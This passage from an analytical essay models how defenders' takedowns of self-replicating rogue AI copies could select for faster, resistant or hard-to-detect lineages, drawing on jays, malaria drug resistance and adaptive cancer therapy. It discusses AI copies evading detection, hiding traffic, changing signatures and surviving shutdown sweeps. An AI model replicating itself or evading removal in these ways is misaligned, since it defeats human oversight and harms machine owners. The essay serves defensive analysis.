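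Other snails provide better evidence. Tucker reports an experiment in which Reid changed the proportions of yellow and dark snails on isolated mangrove trees, and whichever colour was rare survived better. *Negative frequency-dependent selection maintains shell banding polymorphisms in two marine snails* (Estévez, Galindo and Rolán-Alvarez, 2021) analysed counts from 7 years in Spain and 21 years in Sweden. Banded snails' share of the population tended to fall after years when they were relatively common and rise after years when they were rare. The trend was strong when the seven Swedish populations were combined, but statistically significant in only one of them taken alone.

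Counts like these can exaggerate the effect. If a sample happens to include too many banded snails one year, the next sample will probably show a fall even if the population has not changed. The counts also don't identify a predator. Johannesson and Butlin, who collected the Swedish data, warn that biologists often credit search images without ruling out other explanations.

The most direct field test of search images did not support them. Female damselflies come in several colour types, and many biologists had assumed that males form a search image of the most common type and harass it disproportionately often. Piersanti, Salerno and colleagues (2021), in *Tests of search image and learning in the wild*, followed 79 males for a total of 60 hours. The males met the rarer, male-coloured females more often, and they harassed both types at similar rates. A male's earlier mating attempts with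 one type did not affect how he later reacted to it.

This result identifies a weak step in applying the argument to AI, though it does not refute the work on jays, because males looking for mates are not predators. Piersanti and colleagues found that female damselflies had considerable control over how noticeable they were because they could change their behaviour. The moths in the jay experiments stayed where the computer put them. An AI copy could choose when to contact other machines and how much traffic to send. If a common lineage kept its activity low, analysts might encounter it less often than a rarer, more active one, and its numbers would not draw the attention that the view relies on.

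### When predators take the odd one out

Search images matter mainly for prey that is hard to see, which is a problem for a view about lineages that are common and loud. In the experiment with evolving moths, the jays found 92% of the most conspicuous ones, and it made no difference whether a moth resembled the last one they had found. They found 76% of the best-hidden moths and were much more likely to miss one that looked unfamiliar. Tucker got a similar result when people used a light pen to remove shapes from a computer screen. They favoured the common shape only when the shapes blended into the background.

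Kamil and Bond report that Bond's pigeons took a disproportionately large share of the more common grain when it lay on gravel that matched it, and of the rarer grain on a plain grey background. Soane and Clarke (1973), in *Evidence for Apostatic Selection by Predators using Olfactory Cues*, had written that predators overlook rare forms even when those forms are obvious. The later experiments suggest this is often wrong.

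Most of a loud lineage's extra risk would probably come from its loudness rather than its numbers. That could still hurt a fast copier badly, but in the model, loudness alone never produced a stable mix.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that birds in other experiments switched from favouring the common form to favouring the rare one when researchers put out artificial prey at high density. Allen and Weale (2005), in *Anti-apostatic selection by wild birds on quasi-natural morphs of the land snail*, call this anti-apostatic selection and note that it reduces variety in the prey. Perhaps an unusual item stands out among many identical ones. Most of the evidence comes from artificial food in simple colours, so it is unclear how often this happens in nature.

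Some defenders use anomaly detection, software that learns what normal activity on a network looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Whether it would catch rare AI variants more easily than common ones depends on what it has learned to treat as normal. If it learned on a clean network, every rogue copy is unusual, and the most common lineage should set off the alarm as easily as the rarest. But if a common lineage was already running on the network when the software learned, it may treat that lineage's traffic as normal. A rare variant with different traffic would then stand out, and the common lineage would be safer because it was common. This is an inference from how such software generally works, and nobody has observed it with rogue AI.

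If b is 0.5 in the model, defenders favour rare lineages as targets. When they again remove 1,000 of 10,000 copies a day, a lineage with 9,000 copies loses about 8% of them a day, while one with 1,000 loses 25%. These takedowns add to a fast copier's advantage if it is the larger lineage. If it is a newcomer, they drive it out, because the gap of about 17 percentage points in daily losses far exceeds a growth advantage of 0.05 a day. Targeting rare lineages could therefore protect a network against a new fast copier but make an established one harder to dislodge.

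### Detections that do not fade

A jay's search image is temporary. Once a type of moth becomes rare, the jay meets it less often and turns to other prey, so the rare type can recover. A detection rule stays in force until somebody deletes it. If defenders write a rule against a fast copier that has become common, the software keeps removing its copies at the same rate even after the copier declines. The rule could therefore eliminate a lineage that predation like the jay's would only have held in check.

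A rule that keeps removing a lineage after it becomes rare helps defenders if the fast copier was the common lineage when they wrote the rule. But suppose a slow lineage spread first, and a fast copier with a different signature appeared after defenders had written a rule for the slow one. Jays lose interest in a type of prey as it becomes rare, which gives it a chance to recover. The rule would keep removing the slow lineage, and the fast copier would take over its machines.

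As Kamil and Bond explain, Bond realised in 1974, while thinking about birds, that a predator's learning to recognise new prey cannot by itself keep a mixture of prey types stable. Once the predator knows every type, a rare type has no further advantage unless the predator quickly forgets it, which seemed very unlikely, or still favours the common type. Security software is similar to a predator that learns and does not forget, so a rare lineage is safe from it only until somebody writes a rule to detect that lineage.

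Software can check a file against thousands of rules, so looking for one lineage doesn't make it worse at recognising another. The interference that made jays miss unfamiliar moths would have to come from the people involved, who have limited hours for studying samples, obtaining court orders and cleaning machines. To keep concentrating on whichever lineage is common, they have to shift their effort as the numbers change, because the rules don't redirect it automatically.

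Defenders can also share what they learn, which the jays in these experiments could not do. Two of the six jays learned to find the best-hidden moth, but the other four did not benefit. A firm that works out how to recognise a lineage can send the rule to every other firm the same day, so the response to a common lineage could be much stronger than the jays' was.

Noticing the lineage and writing the rule take the most time. The birds in Tennessee changed targets within a day or two after the researchers reversed the proportions. If defenders took two weeks, a lineage that doubled every three days would grow about 25-fold in that time, and one that doubled every four days about 11-fold, so the delay would favour the faster copier.

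## The view that removing the majority frees the resistant minority

Defenders could target the common lineage quickly and accurately and still make their problem worse. If some copies are harder to remove than others, each round of takedowns increases the resistant copies' share of the population. It may also free up machines for them by removing their competitors. A campaign that removed nine in ten copies would look successful for a few weeks, until the remaining tenth had spread and defenders found that the same methods could not remove most of them.

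### A warning about imperfect containment

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make this argument directly about AI in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026). The paper examines when AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution and how people could govern them if they did. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people decide which systems to copy, as when a developer tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the best. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody decides, and whatever leaves the most copies spreads. A rogue population would be in an ecosystem scenario, since defenders would influence which copies died but not which ones reproduced.

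The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the researchers' warning that imperfect containment of something that evolves is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". They argue that containment selects most strongly for the ability to get around it, as heavy use of antibiotics selects for resistance. Boudry thinks they overstate how close AI is to evolving in this way, but he accepts the point about containment. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds a comparison to pests becoming resistant to pesticides. It also gives the researchers' main recommendation, that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

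Takedowns select for resistance only if copies differ in how easily defenders can remove them and pass that difference on, so "bound to" is too strong. Even then, another trait may give a larger advantage, because resistance helps a copy only by preventing losses. If defenders remove 2% of ordinary copies a day, a copy they cannot remove gains an advantage of 0.02 a day, while the fast copier in the earlier model gained 0.05 from speed alone. Selection for resistance is stronger than selection for speed only when takedowns are heavy, so the warning applies most to defenders who remove the largest share of copies.

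Complete control over reproduction would avoid the problem, but it is hard to see how anyone could impose it on small models that people have already downloaded. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They say this ability did not evolve but makes a shift to the ecosystem scenario possible. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators have no way to measure when a system has crossed from one scenario to the other.

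### How competitive release works

Takedowns raise a resistant lineage's share of the population simply by removing other copies. They may also make it grow faster in absolute terms, by freeing machines it can use. Biologists call this second effect *competitive release*, in which a suppressed minority grows faster after losing its dominant competitor.

Suppose a network's insecure machines have room for 1,000 copies. They hold 900 copies of a susceptible lineage, which takedowns can remove, and 10 copies of a resistant lineage, which takedowns can't remove. Either lineage would grow at 0.1 a day on an empty network, and this rate falls in proportion to the share of places taken. With 910 places taken, the resistant lineage grows at 0.1 × (1 − 910/1,000), or 0.009 a day. Defenders then remove 90% of the susceptible copies, leaving 90 of them and the 10 resistant ones. The resistant lineage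 now grows at 0.1 × (1 − 100/1,000), or 0.09 a day, ten times as fast as before.

The takedown itself raises the resistant share from 1.1% to 10%. The room it frees does not change that share further, because the surviving susceptible copies also grow at 0.09 a day. After about 45 days the population is back at 910 copies, 91 of them resistant. If defenders repeat the takedown then, and again when the population next recovers, around day 84, resistant copies make up 92% of those left after the third round. Without any takedowns, the resistant lineage would have stopped growing at 11 copies.

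The example assumes that the two lineages compete for the same scarce machines. If the network had room for a million copies, the resistant lineage would grow at almost exactly 0.1 a day before and after the takedown. Its share would still jump to 10%, but it would have no more copies than if defenders had done nothing, and the other lineage would have 810 fewer. Removing the majority would then clearly help defenders. A replicator that had only just begun to spread would probably have plenty of room, so competitive release is mainly a danger late in an outbreak, or on types of device that have no room left for more copies.

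Unlike a drug, defenders can also close the security hole on each machine they clear. If copies look for new machines at random, the 810 repaired machines are as useless to the resistant lineage as occupied ones, and its growth stays at 0.009 a day. If defenders delete the copies but leave the machines insecure, the resistant lineage can spread to all 810.

### Malaria in mice

The best evidence for competitive release comes from medicine. Read, Day and Huijben (2011), in *The Evolution of Drug Resistance and the Curious Orthodoxy of Aggressive Chemotherapy*, argue that trying to clear an infection as fast as possible can speed up the spread of resistance. Their main case is malaria. Most people with the most common deadly form carry more than one strain of the parasite. Some carry more than 15, a few of which make up less than 1% of the parasites. The strains probably compete mainly for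 red blood cells. Read and colleagues estimate that if one of the rare strains were drug-resistant, aggressive treatment could increase its transmission more than a hundredfold.

Researchers cannot ethically infect people or withhold treatment to test this, so they used mice and a rodent malaria. They gave each mouse a million drug-sensitive parasites and either a million resistant ones or ten. Some mice then received the drug pyrimethamine once a day for four days. In untreated mice, resistant parasites that started at ten produced almost none of the forms that mosquitoes pick up. In treated mice, the sensitive parasites collapsed and the resistant ones took over, expanding most where they had started at ten.

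Partly resistant variants can also benefit when their competitors are removed. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* describes mice infected with "drug-selected" parasites, which the drug artesunate still cleared, but more slowly. These parasites multiplied once treatment had removed their competitors, and they reached their highest numbers in the mice that received the strongest treatment. An AI lineage that was merely slow to take down might benefit in the same way.

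Read and colleagues conclude that doctors should impose no more selection for resistance than they need to. They admit that if preventing resistance were the only goal, the best policy would usually be to treat no one. But high doses also leave fewer parasites in which new resistance can arise. In *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, Day and Read (2016) find that the best dose depends on whether this effect is stronger than the selection for resistance.

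Even a sound principle may be hard to put into practice. Read and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 24 Mexican villages to four ways of applying insecticide and tracked resistance in mosquitoes for several years. None of the strategies meant to manage resistance slowed its spread.

### Using sensitive bacteria to contain resistant ones

If sensitive competitors hold a resistant strain back, keeping some of them alive might help. Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, tested this with the gut bacterium *E. coli* and the antibiotic doxycycline. They put the same small number of resistant bacteria into two vials. To one they added nine sensitive bacteria for each resistant one, which brought that vial to the highest density they had decided to tolerate. A computer then added just enough antibiotic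 to try to hold the mixed vial at that density, and gave the other vial the same doses. Any difference between the vials would then come from the sensitive bacteria, not the drug.

The resistant bacteria on their own passed the limit in six to nine hours. In almost every run, the mixed vial stayed below it for the whole experiment, which lasted more than 18 hours. But when Hansen and colleagues halved the limit, the mixed vials passed it about as soon as the resistant-only vials, because too few sensitive bacteria were left to compete. Even in the successful runs, most of the bacteria in the mixed vials were resistant by the end, so the sensitive ones had delayed the takeover without stopping it.

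The network with room for 1,000 copies behaves in much the same way. Suppose defenders set a limit on the total number of copies and remove only enough susceptible ones to stay at it. The resistant lineage, starting from 10 copies, will eventually reach that limit on its own. The table compares how long this takes with how long it takes if defenders remove every susceptible copy on the first day.

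| Copies that defenders tolerate | Days until resistant copies alone reach the limit, with susceptible copies left in place | Days if defenders remove all susceptible copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 24 |
| 500 | 78 | 46 |
| 910 | 501 | 69 |

Containment works better for defenders who can tolerate a larger population. Holding back would gain them more than a year if they could tolerate 910 copies, but less than two days if they could tolerate only 100.

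### Adaptive therapy in prostate cancer

Cancer doctors have tried a version of this idea on patients. In adaptive therapy, they give a drug until a tumour has shrunk by a set amount, then stop and let it regrow, so that drug-sensitive cells survive to compete with resistant ones. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports on 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. They stopped taking the drug abiraterone when their PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks tumour size, fell to half its starting level, and resumed when it returned to the starting level. The researchers compared them with 16 men at the same hospital who took the drug continuously.

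The cancer began to progress after a median of 33.5 months in the adaptive group and 14.3 months in the comparison group. Median survival was 58.5 months, compared with 31.3 months. The men in the adaptive group spent 46% of their time off the drug, and four were still going through treatment cycles without progression after 53 to 70 months.

These differences are large, but the groups were small and not randomised. The researchers took the comparison patients from medical records, and those patients had chosen standard treatment. Earlier randomised trials had found intermittent hormone treatment no better than continuous treatment. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an initial eight months of continuous treatment, which in their simulations killed nearly all the sensitive cells before the pauses began. Their explanation is plausible, but they developed it after the results were known.

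The randomised trial ANZadapt should give a firmer answer. Its registry entry, *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*, gives a planned enrolment of 168 men. In August 2026, the *ANZadapt* web page from ANZUP, the group leading the trial, listed it as in follow-up and gave no results. Other cancers may respond less well. *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, a study in mice, reports that both factors limit the therapy.

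### Why predators and antibiotics seem to disagree

Jays that concentrate on common moths preserve a mixture of types, while antibiotics that kill the common strain can leave only resistant bacteria. Both remove the majority and help the minority, so it may seem odd that the example of the jays supports targeting the common lineage and the example of antibiotics counts against it.

The cases differ in why the minority survives, and therefore in whether it stays protected as it grows. A rare moth survives because the jays have not learned to look for it, but they learn once it becomes common. Resistant bacteria survive because the drug does not kill them, however common they become.

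In the earlier model, with 1,000 takedowns a day among 10,000 copies, the fast copier settled at 63% of the population, where the slower lineage drew a quarter of the takedowns. If takedowns do not work on the slower lineage at all, all 1,000 successful takedowns fall on the fast copier, which loses at least a tenth of its copies each day, and a larger fraction as it shrinks. Its advantage of 0.05 is too small to offset those losses at any share of the population, so it dies out and leaves a population that defenders cannot remove.

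If the resistant lineage is also the faster copier, takedowns only speed up its victory.

Kamil and Bond's jays limited the spread of a new moth that was merely unfamiliar, but another that was very hard to see came to dominate.

Early on, defenders might not be able to tell whether a lineage is resistant or just unfamiliar, since either kind would be small and seldom hit by takedowns. They could find out by trying hard to remove it while it is still small. If a security firm studies a few samples and writes a detection rule that works, the lineage was just unfamiliar. If the lineage changes its signature with every copy, or runs on machines in a country where the police will not act, more attention may achieve little.

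A lineage that resists one kind of takedown may still be vulnerable to another. Doctors combine drugs for the same reason. Read and colleagues cite the World Health Organization's calculation that if a malaria parasite has a one-in-10¹² chance of resisting one drug, its chance of resisting two drugs that work independently is one in 10²⁴. If one AI copy in a thousand could evade a search for known files, and one in a thousand could evade a block on its network traffic, only one in a million would evade both, provided the two abilities were unrelated. They may not be, because a copy that is good at hiding its files may well be good at hiding its traffic.

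### Should defenders leave some copies in place?

The medical evidence suggests a policy of leaving some easily removed copies running so that they keep the resistant ones off the machines. *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a guide for doctors, suggests that maximum dosing may be the worse choice when resistant cells are already present and the cancer can't be cured. Both conditions could have equivalents in a large rogue AI outbreak.

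The most obvious drawback is the harm that the spared copies do. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that for some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, no number of bacteria is acceptable. A rogue AI copy takes over somebody's machine, may use it to break into others, and could be doing anything from sending spam to attacking a hospital. In the network with room for 1,000 copies, repeated takedowns keep the population at an average of about 540 over the first 84 days, compared with nearly 1,000 if defenders held back completely. Defenders who held back would be accepting almost twice as much harm now in return for a population that is easier to deal with later.

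Spared copies could also become resistant themselves. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* (2017) calculates a "balance threshold" for this risk in infections. Keeping sensitive microbes alive slows the growth of resistant ones if the resistant population is above the threshold. Below it, keeping them alive does harm, because they supply new resistant mutants faster than they suppress the existing ones. Bacteria rarely mutate to resistance, which is why Hansen and colleagues could ignore mutation in their vials. An AI copy might deliberately change its own files or traffic after noticing that similar copies had disappeared, and pass the change on to its descendants. If many copies could do this, the threshold would be far higher than for bacteria, and leaving them in place would usually be a mistake.

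Adaptive therapy also relies on resistant cells doing worse than sensitive ones when there is no drug. Zhang and colleagues reason that they should, because a resistant cell uses resources on the machinery that protects it. They had no direct measurements of this disadvantage for abiraterone, and inferred it from sensitive cells being in the majority before treatment. That inference would be risky for AI, where a susceptible lineage might be in the majority only because somebody released it first.

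Nobody has measured whether resistance to takedown puts an AI lineage at a disadvantage in other ways. Some kinds of resistance probably do, because a copy that kept its traffic low to avoid notice would have fewer chances to spread. Other kinds, such as changing a file name, have no such disadvantage.

Even if resistance greatly slowed copying, the resistant lineage might not shrink during a pause in takedowns. Suppose it copied at half the speed of the susceptible one. After the first takedown in the worked example, it would still grow from 10 copies to about 31 while the population recovered to 910, so the pause would slow its rise but not undo it. It would shrink only if the susceptible copies pushed it off machines it already held, or if machines changed hands often enough for the faster copier to keep winning them. The cancer model of Zhang and colleagues relies on the first kind of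 advantage, since its sensitive cells suppress resistant ones more than the reverse, but there is no evidence that easily removed AI copies have this advantage.

Defenders would also need to know how many copies of each kind there were. Doctors can follow a prostate tumour with a blood test every few weeks. *Clonal evolution in gastrointestinal cancers* lists what an adaptive protocol requires, including a signal that reliably tracks population size, thresholds set in advance and a rapid test. Defenders would mostly have to rely on detections, and copies that are hard to remove will often be hard to detect too. They could believe they were holding the population at 500 while missing a few hundred more.

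Somebody would also have to persuade everyone to hold back from takedowns. A hospital that finds a rogue copy on its network will remove it, regardless of how that affects the balance between lineages elsewhere, and it would be hard to argue that the hospital should not.

Delaying a takedown might make sense for a short time if defenders were close to having a method that worked on both lineages and an immediate takedown would free machines for the resistant one. Without such a method, delay has no value, because the resistant lineage eventually fills the network anyway. Where defenders can reach the machines, it is better to repair them while removing the copies, which keeps the resistant lineage from taking them over without leaving any copies running. Some cheap devices never receive security updates, though, and their owners may have to unplug them.

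## The view that every lineage should be hit early

Takedowns can favour the variants that copy fastest or hide best only if some copies survive. Defenders have the best chance of removing every copy while the population is small, so on this view they should go after each lineage as soon as they find it, even if it has only a dozen copies, rather than spend that time working out which lineage is largest.

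Doctors have followed similar advice for a century. Day and Read trace it to Paul Ehrlich, the German physician behind the first effective drug for syphilis, whose rule was to "hit hard". Their reasons are that a high dose kills susceptible microbes quickly, leaving fewer to produce resistant mutants, and that it may also kill microbes that are only partly resistant. *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance* adds that early high doses most quickly shrink the population that resistant microbes come from.

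Both reasons could apply to rogue AI, though nobody has tested either. A smaller population makes fewer new copies, so there are fewer chances for one to be harder to remove. And defenders facing only a few dozen copies could spend days on a lineage that was merely slow to take down.

### The eradication threshold

Suppose a population of N copies grows at a daily rate g, and defenders remove R copies a day. The population changes by gN − R each day, so it shrinks if N is below R/g and grows if N is above it. With 100 takedowns a day and 10% daily growth, the threshold is 1,000 copies.

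Below the threshold, the decline speeds up because the same 100 takedowns remove a larger fraction of a shrinking population, which reaches zero after (1/g) × ln[R/(R − gN)] days. Above the threshold, takedowns delay growth but don't stop it.

At this growth rate, the population doubles about once a week. The table shows what happens if defenders start takedowns at different population sizes. The last column assumes that one new copy in 10,000 happens to be resistant to takedown, a figure chosen only for illustration.

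| Copies when takedowns start | Outcome | New copies made meanwhile | Chance that at least one is resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Extinct in 4 days | 57 | 0.6% |
| 600 | Extinct in 9 days | 316 | 3% |
| 950 | Extinct in 30 days | 2,046 | 19% |
| 1,200 | Grows to 5,000 in 30 days | 6,796 | 49% |

Defenders who start at 600 copies finish in nine days. If they wait a week, the copies double to 1,200, and the same staff using the same methods lose. To win from there, they would need more than 120 takedowns a day, and that number doubles with each further week of waiting.

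*Rapid evolution and host immunity drive the rise and fall*, a study of one patient's lung infection, notes that antibiotics are also most toxic to bacteria at low density. The patient's immune system had cut the number of bacteria at least tenfold before treatment began, which may have made the drug more effective.

The eradication threshold is lower than R/d, the population size below which takedowns could stop a fast copier from taking over in the earlier model. R/d depends on the difference between two lineages' growth rates, while the eradication threshold depends on the growth rate itself. With 1,000 takedowns a day, defenders could restrain a fast copier with an advantage of 0.05 in a population of up to 20,000. They could wipe out a population growing at 0.15 a day only if it numbered less than about 6,700. Defenders who miss the chance to eradicate a population may therefore still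 be able to influence its mix of lineages.

The arithmetic optimistically assumes that defenders can always find 100 copies a day. The last few copies would probably take much longer to find than the first few hundred.

### Why size is a poor guide to what comes first

If every lineage grows at the same rate, the order in which defenders attack them does not affect whether the whole population dies out. Removing 100 copies a day has the same effect on the total whichever lineage they come from.

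The order in which defenders attack lineages matters when growth rates differ. Suppose a slow lineage has 1,200 copies and grows at 0.05 a day, while a fast one has 100 copies and grows at 0.15. Defenders can again remove 100 copies a day. If they always attack the larger lineage, they spend the first twelve days on the slow one. By then the fast one has grown, and each has about 570 copies. Together they then add 114 copies a day, more than defenders can remove, and after a month there are about 2,000 copies in total.

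If defenders start with the fast lineage instead, they eliminate it in about a day. By then the slow lineage has grown to about 1,270 copies, still well below its threshold of 2,000, and they clear it in another 20 days.

Ranking lineages by growth rate would work even better than attacking all of them, but in the first weeks defenders would have too few detections to measure growth rates. A lineage with a dozen copies could be a slow one that has been running for months or a fast one that started last week. Removing a dozen copies takes little effort, so it makes sense for defenders to do it without waiting to find out. This argument is weaker if each new lineage takes a lot of work before the first takedown, such as studying samples and writing a detection rule. Three analysts facing fifty small lineages would have to decide which to study first.

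### When a high dose helps and when it backfires

Ehrlich's rule deals with the supply of resistant microbes, but it leaves out how well they do once they exist. Day and Read put both effects into one calculation. They define a resistance hazard, H, so that the chance of resistance emerging in a patient is 1 − e^(−H). The hazard has two parts:

H = D + S

D is the hazard from resistant mutants that arise during treatment. At each moment, Day and Read multiply the rate at which mutants appear by the chance that a new mutant avoids extinction, then add this up over the whole treatment. S is the hazard from resistant microbes already present at the start. If there are n of them and each has a chance π of avoiding extinction, S is −n ln(1 − π). For example, ten resistant microbes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one survives and spreads.

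A higher dose usually reduces the number of new mutants, because fewer susceptible microbes are left to produce them. But it also improves each mutant's chances by removing the competitors that were suppressing it, an effect called competitive release.

At very low doses those competitors keep new mutants rare. At extremely high doses, perhaps beyond what any patient could survive, the drug kills even the resistant microbes. The hazard is therefore greatest at intermediate doses. Doctors can only use doses in the range from the smallest that works to the largest the patient can tolerate, so the best choice is at one end of that range. Day and Read say that experiments have confirmed this peak more consistently than almost anything else in the field.

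They illustrate this with two simulated infections that differ only in how much of the drug the resistant strain can withstand. They ran each simulation 5,000 times at each dose and counted resistance as having emerged if the resistant strain reached a density of 100. The largest tolerable dose worked best if it also held back the resistant strain; otherwise, the smallest effective dose worked best. In the second case, high doses led to few but very large resistant outbreaks, while low doses led to more outbreaks that were mostly too small to matter.

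For takedowns, the dose would be the share of copies that defenders remove each day. The largest tolerable dose would be the point beyond which the removals do more damage than the copies, for instance by cutting hospitals off from the internet. If the comparison holds, a moderate campaign could be worse than either a very light or a very heavy one.

Early in an outbreak, though, the case for a heavy campaign is stronger than it is in medicine. Competitive release is weak while copies have plenty of room, so removing susceptible copies does little to help the resistant ones that already exist. It also leaves fewer copies from which new resistant ones can arise.

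The immune system also makes light treatment more attractive in medicine. Day and Read simulated a short infection that the patient's immune system could clear, so the drug only had to limit the damage until then. Nothing similar would clear rogue copies, so a light campaign against them would have no natural end. However, Day and Read report that the same two effects compete in a model of chronic infection, so their general point does not depend on a quick recovery.

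### Counting the first resistant copy

Other modellers have defended Ehrlich's rule. Ankomah and Levin simulated antibiotics and the immune system working together, and concluded that a high dose for the full course usually cleared infections better than moderate treatment and made resistance less likely. They also found that, beyond a certain point, raising the dose further brought no more benefit.

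Day and Read attribute much of the disagreement to different definitions of emergence. Ankomah and Levin counted resistance as emerging when the first resistant microbe appeared. Day and Read counted it only when resistant microbes became numerous enough to cause symptoms or infect someone else. In both models, high doses make the first resistant microbe less likely to appear.

Day and Read's definition is more useful for a patient, who is not harmed by a single resistant microbe. For rogue AI, the first resistant copy may matter more. Suppose each copy in its lineage makes an average of 0.15 new copies a day, and owners who reset their devices remove 5% of the lineage a day. On a network with plenty of room, the lineage has a one in three chance (0.05/0.15) of dying out by luck, and otherwise it keeps growing. If most first copies start lasting lineages, preventing those first copies is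 nearly the whole task, and Ankomah and Levin's measure is close to the right one.

### Short and long courses of antibiotics

Recent antibiotic trials show that patients often do just as well with less treatment, but they mostly tested how long treatment should last, not how strong it should be, so they are limited evidence against hitting hard. They also did not test when treatment should start, and "hit early" is mainly advice about timing. *treatment timing shifts benefits short and long antibiotic treatment over infection* argues that the debate has conflated duration with strength and has rarely considered timing. In its model, either a short or a long course could be better, depending partly on when treatment started.

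Doctors used to tell patients to finish every course of antibiotics, partly to prevent resistance. According to *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections*, the spread of resistance in the late 1990s prompted many trials of shorter courses. *Antibiotic Therapy Duration for Multidrug-Resistant Gram-Negative Bacterial Infections* (2025) reports that three to seven days usually work as well as seven to fourteen for many common infections. *An Update on Recent Clinical Trial Data in Bloodstream Infection* describes a trial in which Yahav and colleagues randomly assigned 604 hospital patients with bloodstream infections to 7 or 14 days of antibiotics. Within 90 days, 45.8% of the short-course group and 48.3% of the long-course group died, relapsed or had another serious setback such as readmission.

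The evidence that shorter courses prevent resistance is weaker. *Longer durations of piperacillin/tazobactam treatment cause more prolonged alteration of colonization resistance* notes that some randomised trials found more resistance after longer courses, but that many trials were too small to tell. In observational studies of bloodstream infections, *Seven versus fourteen days for resistant bloodstream infections* found a trend towards less resistance with shorter courses, but it was never statistically significant. The largest of those studies, with 1,099 patients, found an adjusted difference close to zero.

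Stopping a takedown campaign early would probably work less well than stopping antibiotics early, because a patient's immune system can often deal with the bacteria that remain. If defenders stopped with ten copies left and the population grew at 0.1 a day, it would be back at 600 in about six weeks. The trials of short antibiotic courses are therefore little reason for defenders to stop once detections become rare.

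### Fixing a weakness that all the lineages share

If every lineage spreads through the same weakness, such as devices that accept connections without a password, defenders can also slow them all by fixing it, without choosing a lineage. Suppose a fix reaches enough devices to halve growth from 0.1 to 0.05 a day. The eradication threshold then doubles to 2,000 copies. The population of 1,200 that was too large for 100 takedowns a day to eradicate now dies out in about 18 days.

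Unlike targeting by size, a fix like this doesn't favour small lineages over large ones. It may also reduce the advantage of copying fast. If two lineages grow at 0.15 and 0.10 a day and the fix halves both rates, the difference between the rates shrinks from 0.05 to 0.025.

The fix favours any lineage that spreads some other way. Imagine a third lineage that grows at 0.08 a day by guessing passwords. Before the fix, it loses share to the other two. Afterwards they grow at 0.075 and 0.05, so the third lineage gains on both, whether it has ten copies or ten thousand. AI copies may be unusually good at switching to a new way of spreading. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices on its own.

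The size of AI models is another shared weakness. Security experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) around a monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. An alarm for large transfers would slow every lineage that carries a big model. It would have less effect on lineages built on small models and on copies that download their weights from a public website, an option Zhou and Freeman mention. The website could refuse those downloads, but that would favour copies that carry their own weights. For the same reason that doctors combine drugs, defenders would do better to use both measures.

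Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers far more drastic measures. These include a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which would disable electronics over a huge area, and a shutdown of the global internet. Some copies could survive even these measures. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that some data centres are shielded against electromagnetic pulses, so copies inside them might keep running. An internet shutdown would stop copies from spreading between networks but would not delete any, and they could resume spreading when the connection returned.

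### Copies that nobody finds

Defenders cannot remove copies they do not know about, and a strike that misses a few may only postpone the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described this danger early on in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). Citing METR, Barnett writes that future systems could acquire computing power, copy themselves to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. He concludes that a highly dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult to stop.

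The RepliBench tests and Zhou and Freeman's work on small models have since shown that parts of this scenario are realistic. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had also demonstrated chains of copies spreading between computers in different parts of the world, and it warned that copies loose in the real world would have "no single off switch". None of this work measured the share of hidden copies that defenders could find, which the case for eradication depends on most.

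There is reason to expect that share to be below 100%. Barnett argues that even a cooperative AI company could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted a model, because weights are easy to copy and training leaves many saved versions on different machines. Defenders looking for a rogue AI would have a harder job, since nobody would be giving them access. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an organisation might think it had shut down its AI agents while some kept running as a "shadow population".

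Missing some copies is not always fatal, however. It depends on whether they survived by luck or because of something they can pass on.

Suppose defenders sweep the network once per doubling time, and each sweep has a 90% chance of finding any given copy. A population of 600 falls to 60, doubles to 120, falls to 12, and so on. After five sweeps the expected number left is about 0.1, so there is at least a 90% chance that none remain. Sweeps will shrink the population as long as each finds more than half the copies. This works if the missed copies were on machines that happened to be switched off, because those copies are no harder to find next time.

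If copies survived the first sweep because they were better at hiding, the second sweep would find fewer copies than the first. Suppose 30 of the 600 copies belong to a lineage that defenders cannot detect. After defenders remove the other 570, the hidden lineage grows to 600 in about 30 days, and none of the copies is detectable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts this kind of selection, in which copies that are better at evading detection outcompete the rest.

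Waiting would not have avoided this, because the 30 hidden copies would have kept growing. An early strike at least gives them less time to multiply, and a smaller population is less likely to contain a hidden lineage. The strike could do harm if it prompted the surviving copies to hide, or if defenders mistook it for a complete success and disbanded.

Defenders could easily make that second mistake. In the earlier example of quiet and noisy variants, defenders had a 1% chance each week of noticing a given quiet copy. If ten quiet copies survived and did not replicate for a month, defenders would have about a two-in-three chance of noticing none of them. A month without detections would therefore be weak evidence that a quiet lineage was gone, and defenders would have to keep searching long after the campaign appeared to have succeeded.

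## The view that selection among rogue AIs will matter little

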